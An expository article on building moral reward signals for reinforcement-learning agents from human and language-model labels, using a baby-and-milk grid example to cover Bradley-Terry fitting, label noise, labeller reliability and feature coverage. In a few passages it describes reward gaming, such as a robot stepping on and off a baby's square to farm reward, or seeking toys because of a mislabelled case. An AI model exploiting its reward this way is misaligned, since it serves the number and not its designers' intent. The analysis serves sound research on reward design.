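# Learning moral rewards from human feedback and language-model labels

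## What a moral reward signal is and where its labels come from

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, takes actions in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, after each one. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. The reward usually measures success at a task, such as scoring points in a game or keeping a room at the right temperature.

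A moral reward signal is the part of the reward that should track whether an action is morally acceptable, rather than whether it completes the task. No sensor measures moral acceptability, so designers have to derive the signal from judgments about right and wrong. Each judgment is called a label, and it may be about an action, a state or a pair of alternatives. The labeller may be a person or a large language model.

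### States, actions, policies and rewards

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates the basic terms with a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, such as 65°F, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. A state and an action available in that state form a state-action pair. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state, and a sensible policy turns the heater on below 70°F and off above it. Before training, the thermostat turns the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings wildly. After many episodes, its policy comes close to the sensible one.

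In general a policy π gives each action a probability in each state, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here s and a are the state and action at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because the agent maximises the sum of these rewards, it will accept a penalty now for a larger gain later. A moral penalty inside the reward therefore discourages an action without ruling it out.

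The simplest way to include morality is to add it:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + c \cdot r_{\text{moral}}$$

The coefficient c sets how much moral acceptability counts relative to success at the task. *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2025) writes the reward in this form. Its second term is a shaping reward, which is added to the task reward to steer how the agent behaves. In chatbot training, a learned reward usually replaces the environment's own, and one prompt with one answer is a complete episode (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). An agent that moves through a world, by contrast, already has a task reward, and each of its actions changes the situation it faces next.

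### The running example: Finding Milk

A robot in one corner of a room has to fetch milk from the opposite corner. Babies lie in between, some crying and some not. Wu and Lin (2018) devised this problem in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, using a 10 by 10 grid with 16 babies. This section uses a smaller version from Dubey and colleagues, which they call Finding Milk.

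The grid is 8 by 8. The robot starts at (0, 0), the milk is at (7, 7), and there are 11 babies, 5 crying and 6 asleep. The robot can move up, down, left or right. Entering a baby's square calms a crying baby and wakes a sleeping one. The robot's state consists of the coordinates of the robot, the milk, the nearest crying baby and the nearest sleeping baby, eight numbers in all. The robot's primary goal is to reach the milk in as few steps as possible. It should also comfort as many crying babies as it can and leave the sleeping ones alone.

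The task reward has no term for babies of either kind. Wu and Lin's version gives 20 points for reaching the milk and −1 for any other move. On the smaller grid, 3,432 routes reach the milk in the minimum of 14 moves. Each totals 7 points under Wu and Lin's reward, whether it wakes nobody or several babies, so an agent trained on the task reward alone has no reason to prefer one over another.

Suppose we add a moral term that gives +1 for each crying baby comforted and −1 for each sleeping baby woken. Suppose also that the only way round one sleeping baby adds two moves, the smallest possible detour on a grid, and so loses two points, with nothing else different between the routes. Ignoring discounting, with c = 1 the robot walks through the baby, because waking it loses one point and the detour loses two. With c = 3, waking the baby loses three points, so the robot goes round. The robot's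 behaviour therefore depends on c even when the moral term stays the same.

### Why designers learn the moral part

Dubey and colleagues wrote the +1 and −1 rewards for Finding Milk by hand, and these worked very well, so the task doesn't need a learned reward. The grid is useful because the right answer is known in advance, so a researcher can check a learned reward against it.

The hand-written approach soon runs into trouble outside the grid. Even in the grid, the designer must remember to reward comforting each crying baby only once. Otherwise, at c = 3, a robot can step off a baby's square and back on again, losing two points for the moves and gaining three for the comfort, so it keeps doing this and never goes for the milk. Wu and Lin give two more general objections. First, somebody would have to list every case and put a number on it, which is a lot of work when a shopping robot in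 a supermarket may meet an elderly person who needs help, a lost child or a wet floor. Second, ethical judgments depend on the circumstances, so a rule that was right when the designer wrote it may be wrong in the situation the agent is in. The numbers are also hard to choose. In a driving simulation by Dubey and colleagues, an agent trained with a hand-written bonus for rescuing people pursued rescues even when this caused collisions.

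Rewards for tasks outside ethics can also be hard to write by hand. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg, where it is unclear how to write the reward as a function of the robot's sensors. A simple formula that roughly captures the aim will often produce behaviour that scores well but does not satisfy people's preferences. People can recognise good behaviour much more easily than they can write a formula for it. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, similarly write that people often cannot state their own preferences precisely, and that ethical nuance is hard to write explicitly into training data.

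The case for labels is that people can recognise good behaviour more easily than they can specify it. How much more easily depends on the behaviour. Anyone can see whether a simulated robot has landed a backflip, one of the behaviours Christiano and colleagues taught from human choices, but two careful people may disagree about waking one baby to comfort three.

 Recognition works as a source of labels only as far as there is something for labellers to agree on.

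Labellers also cannot watch everything an agent does. An agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and a person who rewarded each step would have to watch all of it. A second model, called a reward model, can reduce this work by learning from a limited set of labels to predict rewards for unlabelled cases. Christiano and colleagues used one to train agents on Atari games and simulated robots while people judged less than 1% of the agents' interactions with the environment. Teaching the backflip took about an hour of human time.

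*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into three steps: collecting feedback from people, fitting a reward model to it, and training the policy to score well on the reward model. If an AI model supplies the labels and the rest stays the same, the procedure is usually called RLAIF.

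### The forms a label takes

The robot has a sleeping baby on the square to its right and an empty square above it. Moving to either square brings it closer to the milk. A labeller can express the same opinion about this situation in several ways, each of which loses different information.

The label that takes the least effort is a verdict of right or wrong, such as "moving right is wrong" or "moving up is fine". It works poorly when the available answers do not fit the case. If every open move wakes a baby, marking them all wrong does not help the robot find the least bad one. Casper and colleagues describe this as a misspecified choice set.

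A score carries more information than a comparison. The labeller might give −5 to the move right and 0 to the move up, which shows how much worse the move right is. But people find scores harder to produce than comparisons, and their scores are often poorly calibrated. One labeller might give −5 to a move that another gives −2, and the order in which the cases appear can shift the scores.

When labellers compare two options, they only have to say which is better. Christiano and colleagues had contractors compare pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, which took them three to five seconds per pair on average. These choices don't show how much better the preferred option is. Casper and colleagues give an example in which labellers always see that option A is worth 1, but see that option B is worth 10 only 40% of the time and otherwise think it is worth 0. They will choose A 60% of the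 time, even though their own faulty valuations of B average 4. A moral reward built on such choices would rank a small, visible courtesy above a large benefit that most labellers overlook.

In a demonstration, a person steers the robot and the designer records what happens. Wu and Lin treat every recorded state-action pair as one positive label on the action taken. A single walk across the grid yields at least 14 labels, but they reflect the person's mistakes and habits. Demonstrations for a particular task are also expensive, and if only a few people supply them, the agent learns the ethics of those few. Demonstrations are not feasible for some machines, such as a robot with many joints and an inhuman body, because nobody can easily show it how to move.

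Researchers also use rankings of longer lists, corrections and written comments. A language model can supply labels in any of these forms. The model that Dubey and colleagues used returned a probability for each of the robot's four moves, which is closest to a score.

### From choices to a reward

A choice is not yet a number that an agent can maximise. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each option has a hidden score r, and that the probability of a labeller choosing A over B depends on the difference between the scores:

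$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the further A's score is ahead, the closer the probability comes to 1. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. For clips of several steps, they add up each clip's rewards and compare the sums.

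Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose ten labels compare the robot's two moves again, with nine favouring the empty square and one favouring the sleeping baby's square. The standard loss is the average of −log P over the choices the labellers made, and it varies with the gap between the scores as follows.

| Gap in score | Predicted share choosing the empty square | Average loss |
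|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.413 |
| 2.20 | 90% | 0.325 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.418 |

The loss is lowest when the gap is ln 9, or about 2.20, because the predicted share then equals the observed share. At larger gaps, the one dissenting label becomes so improbable that the loss rises again. The reward model might therefore give 0 to the empty square and −2.20 to the sleeping baby's square.

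Suppose ten more labels compare a crying baby's square with an empty one, and eight favour comforting the baby. The gap between the two squares' scores is then ln 4, or 1.39. Adding the earlier gap gives 3.58, so the model predicts that about 97% of choices would favour the crying baby's square over the sleeping baby's, although no labeller has compared the two. In practice, a neural network computes the scores from a description of the state and action, and can score any square on the grid.

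The gap in this fit measures how much the labels agree, not how serious the harm is, which matters especially for a moral reward. If one label in ten is a careless mistake, scratching the floor and injuring a baby can both get a gap of −2.20, because nine in ten labels went against each. Both gaps are then multiplied by the same coefficient c, so they stay equal.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. The added constant can still change the robot's behaviour, because a large enough bonus on every move gives the longest walk the highest total reward. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to an average of zero, partly because comparisons don't determine where zero should be.

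The learned reward also depends on what the designer assumes about mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a labeller answers at random 10% of the time, because people make some errors even in obvious cases. Under that assumption, the same nine votes out of ten imply a gap of ln 17, or 2.83, instead of 2.20.

### A few good labels or many doubtful ones

Finding Milk has at most 256 combinations of a square and a move when the babies' positions are fixed, so one person could judge them all in an afternoon. Few real tasks are this small. Dubey and colleagues expect human samples to give the feedback best aligned with people, but they warn that these samples may be too sparse in a large state-action space, meaning that few of the state-action pairs an agent can reach have a label. A language model can label far more of these pairs, but some of its labels will be wrong.

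Suppose a designer can have either 20 labels from a careful person or 2,000 from a language model that errs one time in five. Which set gives the better moral reward depends on how often a single label is right, whether the errors cancel or recur, which cases the labels cover, and how hard the agent then optimises against the result. Repeated labels on the same case tend to correct the language model's mistakes if those mistakes vary from label to label, but not if it misjudges the same kind of case in the same way each time. The 20 human labels may all concern one corner of the room while the trained robot spends its time in another. And because training pushes the agent towards whatever the learned reward scores highest, a mistake on a handful of squares can matter more than its share of the labels would suggest.

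## How the number and reliability of labels determine what is learned about one case

In one case from Finding Milk, the robot stands beside a sleeping baby and moves onto the baby's square. Several people label the move right or wrong, and some of them make mistakes. The number of labels the designer needs before trusting the result depends on reliability (C), the probability that a single label is correct. For now, we assume that a correct answer exists and that errors in different labels are independent.

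### From votes to a probability

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, worked out what a set of right-or-wrong labels implies about an action. Let Δ be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. If the action was as likely to be right as wrong before anyone labelled it, the probability that it is right becomes

$$P = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

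Each net vote multiplies the odds by C/(1−C). At C = 0.8 that factor is 4, so one net vote gives odds of 4 to 1, two give 16 to 1, and three give 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. At C = 0.55 the factor is only 1.22, and it takes 20 net votes to pass 98%. At C = 0.5 the factor is 1, so adding labels doesn't help.

Wrong labels cancel right ones, so the designer has to collect more labels than the required margin, Δ. If the designer keeps collecting labels until one verdict leads by Δ, the average number needed is Δ(2P − 1)/(2C − 1), where C is the probability that a label is right and P is the probability that the leading verdict is right. This is a standard result for random walks.

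| Reliability C | Net votes needed for 98% | Probability reached | Average number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 20 | 98.2% | 193 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 98.3% | 48 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 98.6% | 12 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 98.5% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 98.8% | 2.4 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 99.7% | 2.2 |

Raising C from 0.55 to 0.6 saves about 145 labels per case. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 saves almost none.

The formula uses only the net count, so at C = 0.8, votes of 3 to 0 and 53 to 50 both give 98.5%. But labels that were right 80% of the time would almost never split 53 to 50. Such a split is good evidence that C is lower than the designer thought, or that people disagree about the case, and a formula with a fixed C does not account for it.

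### When more than one action is acceptable

This formula judges each action by its own labels, so two actions can both come out as right. For their experiments, Griffith and colleagues assumed instead that the labeller has a single best action in mind in each state. The probability of action a is then proportional to

$$C^{\Delta_a}(1-C)^{\sum_{j \neq a} \Delta_j}$$

With two actions, the earlier formula still applies, with Δ now meaning one action's net votes minus the other's. With more actions, the assumption that only one action is best starts to matter, because praise for one action counts against all the others. Suppose that moving up and moving left both avoid the baby, that each has three net votes in its favour at C = 0.8, and that nobody has labelled the other two moves. Judged separately, each has a 98.5% probability of being acceptable. Under the single-best-action assumption,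 each has just under a 50% probability of being the best. This does no harm if the robot only has to pick a route, but an action doesn't become less acceptable because another is also acceptable.

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) had 26 volunteers judge the moves of a Pac-Man player. They used the labels to guide a learning agent, with C, the assumed probability that a label is correct, set to 0.7. The agent averaged 462 points on one board and 413 on another with the volunteers' labels, 444 and 372 with labels from a simulated teacher, and 426 and 354 with no teacher. The simulated teacher knew only one winning strategy and marked moves from other winning strategies as bad, whereas the volunteers approved of several.

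The agent in these experiments chooses actions by multiplying the probability from the labels by its own estimate of which action is best. Policy shaping does not use the labels in the reward, so *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does not count it as an additive shaping reward. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on this rule.

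Griffith and colleagues tested labels of varying reliability and frequency in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, using a simulated labeller. Labels on every action at C = 0.55, barely better than a coin toss, made almost no difference over 300 episodes. Relative to an agent without labels, the gain was −0.01 of the maximum possible reward in Pac-Man and 0.02 in Frogger. With perfect labels on only one action in ten, the gains were 0.21 and 0.16. The perfect labels did better even though the set-up favoured the noisy ones, because the grids are so small that the agent keeps returning to the same states and collects many labels on each, and because the simulated errors are independent.

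### Ethics shaping

Wu and Lin used the same rule to build a moral reward from recorded human behaviour. These data contain only positive labels, so Wu and Lin subtracted the average number of votes in a state from each action's votes, which gave rarely taken actions negative totals. They then applied the single-best-action version of the rule to get a human policy, which gives a probability for each action in each state.

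Their method, which they call ethics shaping, compares this policy with the agent's own by means of the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_a \pi_{\text{agent}}(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{agent}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{human}}(a)}$$

D is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart. It sets the size of the moral reward, while two thresholds determine whether there is any reward at all:

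- The agent gets a penalty of cₙD if it is more likely than people to take the action, and the human probability of that action is below a threshold τₙ close to zero.
- It gets a bonus of cₚD if it is less likely than people to take the action, and the human probability is above a high threshold τₚ.
- Otherwise the moral reward is zero, so that ordinary differences between how people and robots move don't count as ethical failings.

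Suppose the robot can enter a sleeping baby's square or an empty one, τₙ is 5%, and the human policy gives the baby's square a probability of 1.5%, as it would with three net votes at C = 0.8. If the agent enters the baby's square half the time, D is 1.40, so the penalty for that move is 1.40cₙ. The penalty is 3.43cₙ if the agent enters it 90% of the time and 0.02cₙ if it does so 5% of the time. The penalty therefore shrinks as the agent learns to avoid the baby's square and grows again if the agent starts entering it more often.

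The penalty also depends on the amount of data. With ten net votes instead of three, the agent that wakes the baby half the time loses 6.24cₙ instead of 1.40cₙ, although the baby is no worse off.

An uncommon action can also look like a forbidden one. Suppose that in some state people went up three times, down once, and never left or right. Subtracting the average of one vote per action gives 2, 0, −1 and −1. At C = 0.95, the rule then gives 99.7% for up and 0.3% for down. People went down one time in four, yet with τₙ at 1% the agent could be penalised for doing so. The rule treats the votes as evidence about which action is best, but recorded behaviour often reflects habit or indifference.

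Wu and Lin tested ethics shaping with simulated people and C set to 0.95. In the milk task, the simulated people walked at random, except that they avoided sleeping babies and comforted crying babies next to them, in each case with 95% probability. The agent trained with ethics shaping did better at both than an agent trained without it, and took about as long to train. It also comforted more babies than the simulated people did, because it could plan a route past several. In a driving task with injured cats on the road, the agent hit far fewer cats, with no significant change in collisions or task reward. In another driving task, where driving through an elderly person's position counted as a rescue, it rescued more people but earned a slightly lower task reward.

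So the agent learned ethical patterns that nobody had written into its task reward. But the people were simulated, and in the milk task they broke the researchers' rules at random 5% of the time, exactly the error rate that C = 0.95 assumes. A designer working with real people would have to guess C. When Griffith and colleagues tested wrong guesses with labels that were right 80% of the time, setting C to 0.55 removed nearly all the benefit. Setting it to 1.0 sped up learning in their two games, although they warn that overestimates can lead to a worse policy, especially where labels are rare.

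### What random flips cost

Work on reward models usually describes unreliable labels by a flip rate ε, the probability that a label comes out reversed, which equals 1 − C. If a share p of correct labels would favour an option, flips change the share that the designer observes to

$$\tilde{p} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Flips therefore multiply the distance from an even split by 1 − 2ε. The sampling error of a share falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so making up for the weaker signal takes about 1/(1−2ε)² times as many labels. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 6 at 30% and 25 at 40%. If a language model errs randomly one time in five, 2,000 of its labels are about as informative as 720 correct ones.

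Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive the same factor for language models trained on people's choices between answers. In their bound, the number of labels that guarantees a given performance rises by roughly 1/(1−2ε)². They assume that every pair has the same flip rate, that the designer knows it, that the policy has a simple log-linear form, and that the training data cover the relevant features well. They also replace the usual loss L with a corrected one:

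$$\hat{L} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(A \succ B) - \varepsilon\,L(B \succ A)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Here A is the option labelled as preferred. The subtraction removes what flipped labels contribute on average, so the expected loss is the same as with correct labels.

The correction matters because, without it, extra labels restore only the order of two options, not the gap between their scores. If 98% of correct labels would favour an empty square over a sleeping baby's square, the Bradley-Terry gap is 3.89. With 10% of labels flipped, the gap falls to 2.03, and with 20% flipped it falls to 1.31, however many labels the designer collects. In the earlier example, the robot lost two points by going round the baby. If the gap serves as the penalty for waking the baby and c = 1, the robot goes round at a gap of 3.89, only just goes round at 2.03, and walks through the baby at 1.31, although the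 reward model ranks the empty square higher in all three cases. Christiano and colleagues make a correction of this kind when they assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which is equivalent to a 5% flip rate.

### Experiments with corrupted labels

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) measured this shrinkage in practice. He randomly reversed between 0% and 50% of 160,800 human choices between chatbot answers, from the public dataset HH-RLHF, and trained reward models on the results. For a model with 86 million parameters, the average gap in reward between preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of the choices were reversed. For a model with two billion, it halved at about 33%. Reversing 10% of the choices lowered accuracy, the share of held-out choices that the model ranks correctly, by only 0.9 percentage points. A designer who checked only accuracy would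 miss the shrinking gap, which matters because a moral reward has to be large enough to outweigh a task reward.

He also tested how reversed labels affect behaviour. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest. He measured quality with the reward model trained on unreversed labels, not with fresh human judgments. As the share of reversed labels rose, the advantage of the chosen answers over random ones shrank. At 50% it vanished, as expected, because labels reversed half the time carry no information. More worryingly, the top score from every corrupted reward model kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, even where quality did not improve.

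Chowdhury and colleagues also trained policies. They had a language model continue film reviews and used a separate classifier to supply the true reward for a positive tone. They then reversed preferences at random with a probability of 40%. A policy trained against a reward model fitted to these labels earned an average true reward of 0.78, compared with 0.99 for correct labels. The corrected loss raised it to 0.94. At a flip rate of 40%, 10,000 training pairs are equivalent to about 400 correct ones, which was evidently enough to learn a good deal about tone. The researchers had also dropped pairs with similar true rewards, so the task had few hard cases.

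These experiments mostly flip labels uniformly at random, which *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes as the standard protocol. Real errors are probably less evenly spread. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance of a flip as depending on the content of the two answers, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts typically draw more disagreement.

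Wenbin Wu tested how much it matters which labels are wrong. Reversing a random 30% of the labels changed about 20% of the smaller model's preferences. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the clearest difference changed 23%, and reversing the 30% with the smallest difference changed 40%, almost as many as reversing half of all labels at random. This is a problem for a moral reward, because the pairs with the smallest difference are the dilemmas, where labellers are most likely to make mistakes.

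*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy, before any are deliberately reversed. If those errors were random and equally common in the test data, even a perfect reward model would agree with only 61% of the test labels. Yet Wenbin Wu's smaller model agreed with more than 61% even when 30% of its training labels were reversed, and it did better without the reversals. Either the estimate is too high, or some of the labels counted as noisy follow a pattern that a model can learn.

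### Estimating who is reliable

So far every labeller has had the same C. If C differs between labellers, a simple majority vote wastes information. When errors are independent, the best weight for a labeller's vote is ln(C/(1−C)), which is 2.20 at C = 0.9 and 0.41 at C = 0.6. One labeller at 0.9 therefore outweighs five opposing labellers at 0.6, but not six.

The designer rarely knows these reliabilities but can estimate them from how labellers agree and disagree. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) traces the main approach to a model that Dawid and Skene proposed in the late 1970s. The model treats the correct answer to each case as unknown and gives each labeller a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each label for each correct answer. A common way to fit the model is to start from the majority verdicts, estimate each labeller's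 error rates against them, recompute the verdicts using those rates, and repeat until the estimates barely change.

A confusion matrix can distinguish strict labellers from careless ones, which a single C cannot. Suppose someone condemns 98% of wrong actions but also 30% of acceptable ones. Their condemnation multiplies the odds that an action is wrong by about 3, while their approval multiplies the odds that it is acceptable by 35. However, confusion matrices have more parameters to estimate. With M labellers and K possible labels, Ibrahim and colleagues put the number of annotations needed at MK² or more, up to a constant factor.

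Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, estimate each labeller's reliability while the agent learns. They simulated eight labellers with C between 0.2 and 0.9, each commenting on about a fifth of the agent's moves in Pac-Man. The estimates converged on the true values, and the agent did better than one that assumed C = 0.8 for everyone. A labeller at 0.2 was about as useful as one at 0.8, since their labels are right 80% of the time when reversed.

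This method would be risky for moral labels. It judges a labeller partly by comparing their labels with the agent's estimate of the best action, which comes from the task reward. In Finding Milk, the task reward may favour a short route through a sleeping baby. A conscientious labeller would keep objecting to that route, so the method could put their C below 0.5, and the agent would then treat their objections as approval. Comparing labellers with one another avoids this particular problem.

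### Errors that more labels do not remove

Comparing labellers can overestimate their reliability when they share mistakes. Dawid and Skene's model assumes that, once the correct answer is fixed, labellers err independently, so it treats agreement on a shared mistake as evidence of reliability. Ten answers from the same language model can easily share a mistake, but people can repeat errors too. Cederborg and colleagues note that a person who misjudges a state-action pair once may be more likely to misjudge the same pair again.

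Suppose two labellers are each right 80% of the time, and each labels every case 21 times. The first errs at random, so the majority of their labels is right in 99.9% of cases. The second is always right about four cases in five and always wrong about the fifth, so their majority is right in 80% of cases, and even a million labels per case would not change that. On the cases the second labeller gets wrong, all 21 labels agree, and the policy-shaping formula with C = 0.8 puts the odds in favour of the wrong answer at more than four trillion to one.

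Average reliability is a poor guide to how much repeated labels help. The designer needs to know how much of the error is random, changing from one label to the next, and how much is systematic, recurring across labels. Repetition averages out random error but leaves systematic error in place, so a wrong verdict can look certain.

### How many human labels is a biased model worth?

Many moral questions may not have a single correct answer. A designer can instead try to estimate something measurable, such as the share of people who condemn an act. The designer can then also estimate roughly how many human labels one model label can replace.

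Suppose a share p of the relevant population condemns waking one baby to comfort three. If n people from that population label the act, the share who condemn it has a variance of p(1−p)/n. This is largest when opinion is evenly split, so it is never more than 0.25/n. A language model's labels, in contrast, settle on a share that differs from p by some amount b. With unlimited labels the random part disappears and a squared error of b² remains. The human labels become more accurate, on average, once

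$$\frac{0.25}{n} < b^2, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad n > \frac{0.25}{b^2}$$

If the model is off by 10 percentage points on a case, an unlimited number of its labels is about as informative as 25 human labels on that case. The equivalent is about 100 human labels if the model is off by 5 points, and about 625 if it is off by 2. Most of the benefit comes from the early labels. When the model is off by 10 points, its first 100 labels bring the typical error down to about 11 points, and further labels can reduce it only to 10.

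These illustrative numbers assume that the people are a random sample of the population that matters, that they answer independently and sincerely, and that squared error is the right measure of a mistake. They also use the worst case for the human labels. Where 90% of people agree, p(1−p) is only 0.09, and nine human labels are as accurate as a model that is off by 10 points. The same error also matters more in some cases than in others, since 10 points can reverse the majority verdict on an act that 55% of people condemn but not on one that 90% condemn.

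Matching a model that is off by 10 points takes 25 human labels for a single case. If the model is off by that much on each of Finding Milk's 256 state-action pairs, matching it one pair at a time would take 6,400. The number needed per case also depends on who gives the labels. If the human sample is itself off by 5 points, the number rises from 25 to 33, and if it is off by 10, no number of labels from that group will beat the model.

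## How labels on a few cases are extended to a large state-action space

### Counting the cases

With the babies' positions fixed, Finding Milk has 64 states and 4 actions, which makes 256 state-action pairs. If the labels have a reliability of 0.8, five per pair are enough, or about 1,300 in all. One person can give them all in an hour and a half at four seconds a label.

If the babies can lie anywhere, the robot, the nearest crying baby and the nearest sleeping baby can each be on any of 64 squares, so there are up to 64³ × 4 = 1,048,576 state-action pairs. A few of these can't occur, because two babies never share a square. Labeling each pair five times would take about 5.2 million labels, or nearly three years of full-time work.

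Most of the work of labeling every state-action pair would be repetition. For example, moving onto a sleeping baby's square is wrong whether the baby is at (2, 3) or (6, 1). A reward model needs fewer labels because it represents each state-action pair as a set of features and learns how much each feature matters.

### Scoring features instead of pairs

In the simplest reward model, the score is a weighted sum of d features:

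$$r(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a) = \theta_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + \theta_d\phi_d(s,a)$$

Finding Milk needs only two features. The feature φ₁ is 1 if the move enters a crying baby's square and 0 otherwise, and φ₂ is defined the same way for a sleeping baby's square. The twenty comparisons in the earlier Bradley-Terry example give θ₁ = 1.39 and θ₂ = −2.20, and these two weights are enough to score all one million state-action pairs.

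Labels on a few cases can be extended to others only if the features contain whatever makes the action right or wrong. Suppose there is a sleeping baby on each side of the robot. Its state includes only the nearest baby, so a reward computed from that state can't penalise waking the other, however many labels people give.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out how far the fitted weights can be off. They assume that the true reward has this linear form with known features, and that labellers choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Let gᵢ be the true gap in score between the two options in comparison i, and ĝᵢ the gap under the fitted weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, after n comparisons,

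$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat g_i - g_i)^2} \;\le\; K\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where K is a constant that grows with the largest scores the model allows. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features takes about twice as many to keep the error the same. Random flips raise the number further, by the factor 1/(1−2ε)² given earlier.

Labelling state-action pairs one by one amounts to giving each pair its own feature. This raises the number of features, d, from 2 to 1,048,576, and the same guarantee then requires hundreds of thousands of times as many comparisons. The comparisons must also link all the pairs, directly or through a chain, because two groups with no comparisons between them have no common scale. Linking them all takes at least 1,048,575 comparisons.

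### Where the labels lie

The error on the left of that bound is an average over the comparisons people have actually made, so it can be small while the reward is badly wrong elsewhere. Suppose a share q of the comparisons set a crying baby's square against an empty one, and the rest set a sleeping baby's square against an empty one. The bound then limits the error in θ₁ to

$$|\hat\theta_1 - \theta_1| \;\le\; \frac{K}{\sqrt{q}}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

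If half the comparisons involve crying babies, 1/√q is about 1.4. If one in a hundred does, 1/√q is 10, and the designer needs 50 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. If none does, the right-hand side is infinite, and even a million labels on sleeping babies don't show whether to comfort a crying one.

The same thing happens with any number of features. Zhu and colleagues measure how much true reward a policy loses compared with the best possible policy π\*, and for a cautious way of choosing the policy they prove that

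$$\text{loss} \;\le\; K\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}} \;\times\; \left\lVert \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\big(\mathbb{E}_s[\phi(s,\pi^*(s))]-v\big)\right\rVert$$

Σ, which summarises how the labelled options differed, is the average over all comparisons of the difference between the two options' features multiplied by its own transpose. The vector v is a reference point, such as the features of the most common option. The last factor measures coverage. It is small when the labelled comparisons vary in the features that the best actions have, and it grows without limit when they don't. The labels therefore must cover the good actions, but not every possible action. Zhu and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this dependence on coverage by more than a constant factor.

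The cautious rule, called pessimism, scores each policy by the lowest value that the labels leave plausible. An agent that simply maximises the fitted reward lacks the guarantee that pessimism has. In one constructed problem with only four actions, this agent loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons the reward is fitted to.

A single labelling mistake on a rare case can cause such a failure. Suppose 999 comparisons concern sleeping babies, one concerns stepping on a toy, and the labeller clicks the wrong option in that one. Stepping on a toy has won its only comparison, so the best-fitting weight for it is as high as the model allows, and the robot seeks out toys to step on. A pessimistic robot subtracts a large allowance for uncertainty from the estimated reward, so it leaves the toy alone, but it would also avoid a harmless rug that nobody had labelled.

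Neural networks don't fit this theory exactly, because they learn their own features, but they also return a score for inputs unlike any they were trained on. In *FRESH*, Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020) dealt with this by checking whether several networks agreed. A person watched recordings of an agent playing the Atari games Bowling and Skiing and marked its actions and the resulting situations as good or bad. Several small networks on top of shared layers each learned from a different random sample of these labels. The agent got a bonus for choosing the action the networks predicted to be best, but only if they agreed closely enough. In Bowling, the agent averaged about 180 points, compared with about 150 for a human expert.

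Withholding the reward in unfamiliar cases is less safe when the reward consists of moral penalties. In Bowling, the agent only loses the help of a bonus, but in Finding Milk, the robot would not be penalized for waking the baby in the cases nobody had judged. Networks that share layers and labels may also give the same wrong answer.

### Why training moves the agent away from the labelled cases

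Labels often describe what an agent did early in training, when it moved more or less at random. In 14 steps, a robot that moves at random typically ends up about four squares from its starting corner, while a trained robot reaches the opposite corner. If people label the random robot's moves, most of their labels concern squares that the trained robot leaves within a few steps.

The learned reward can lead the agent into states that nobody has labelled. Suppose people have labelled only the half of the room nearest the start, and the reward model treats each square separately. It correctly gives −3 for waking a baby in that half, but it gives 0 everywhere else. One 14-move route wakes a single baby near the start. Another avoids that baby but wakes two near the milk, in the unlabelled half. The learned moral reward is −3 for the first route and 0 for the second, so the trained robot wakes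 two babies instead of one.

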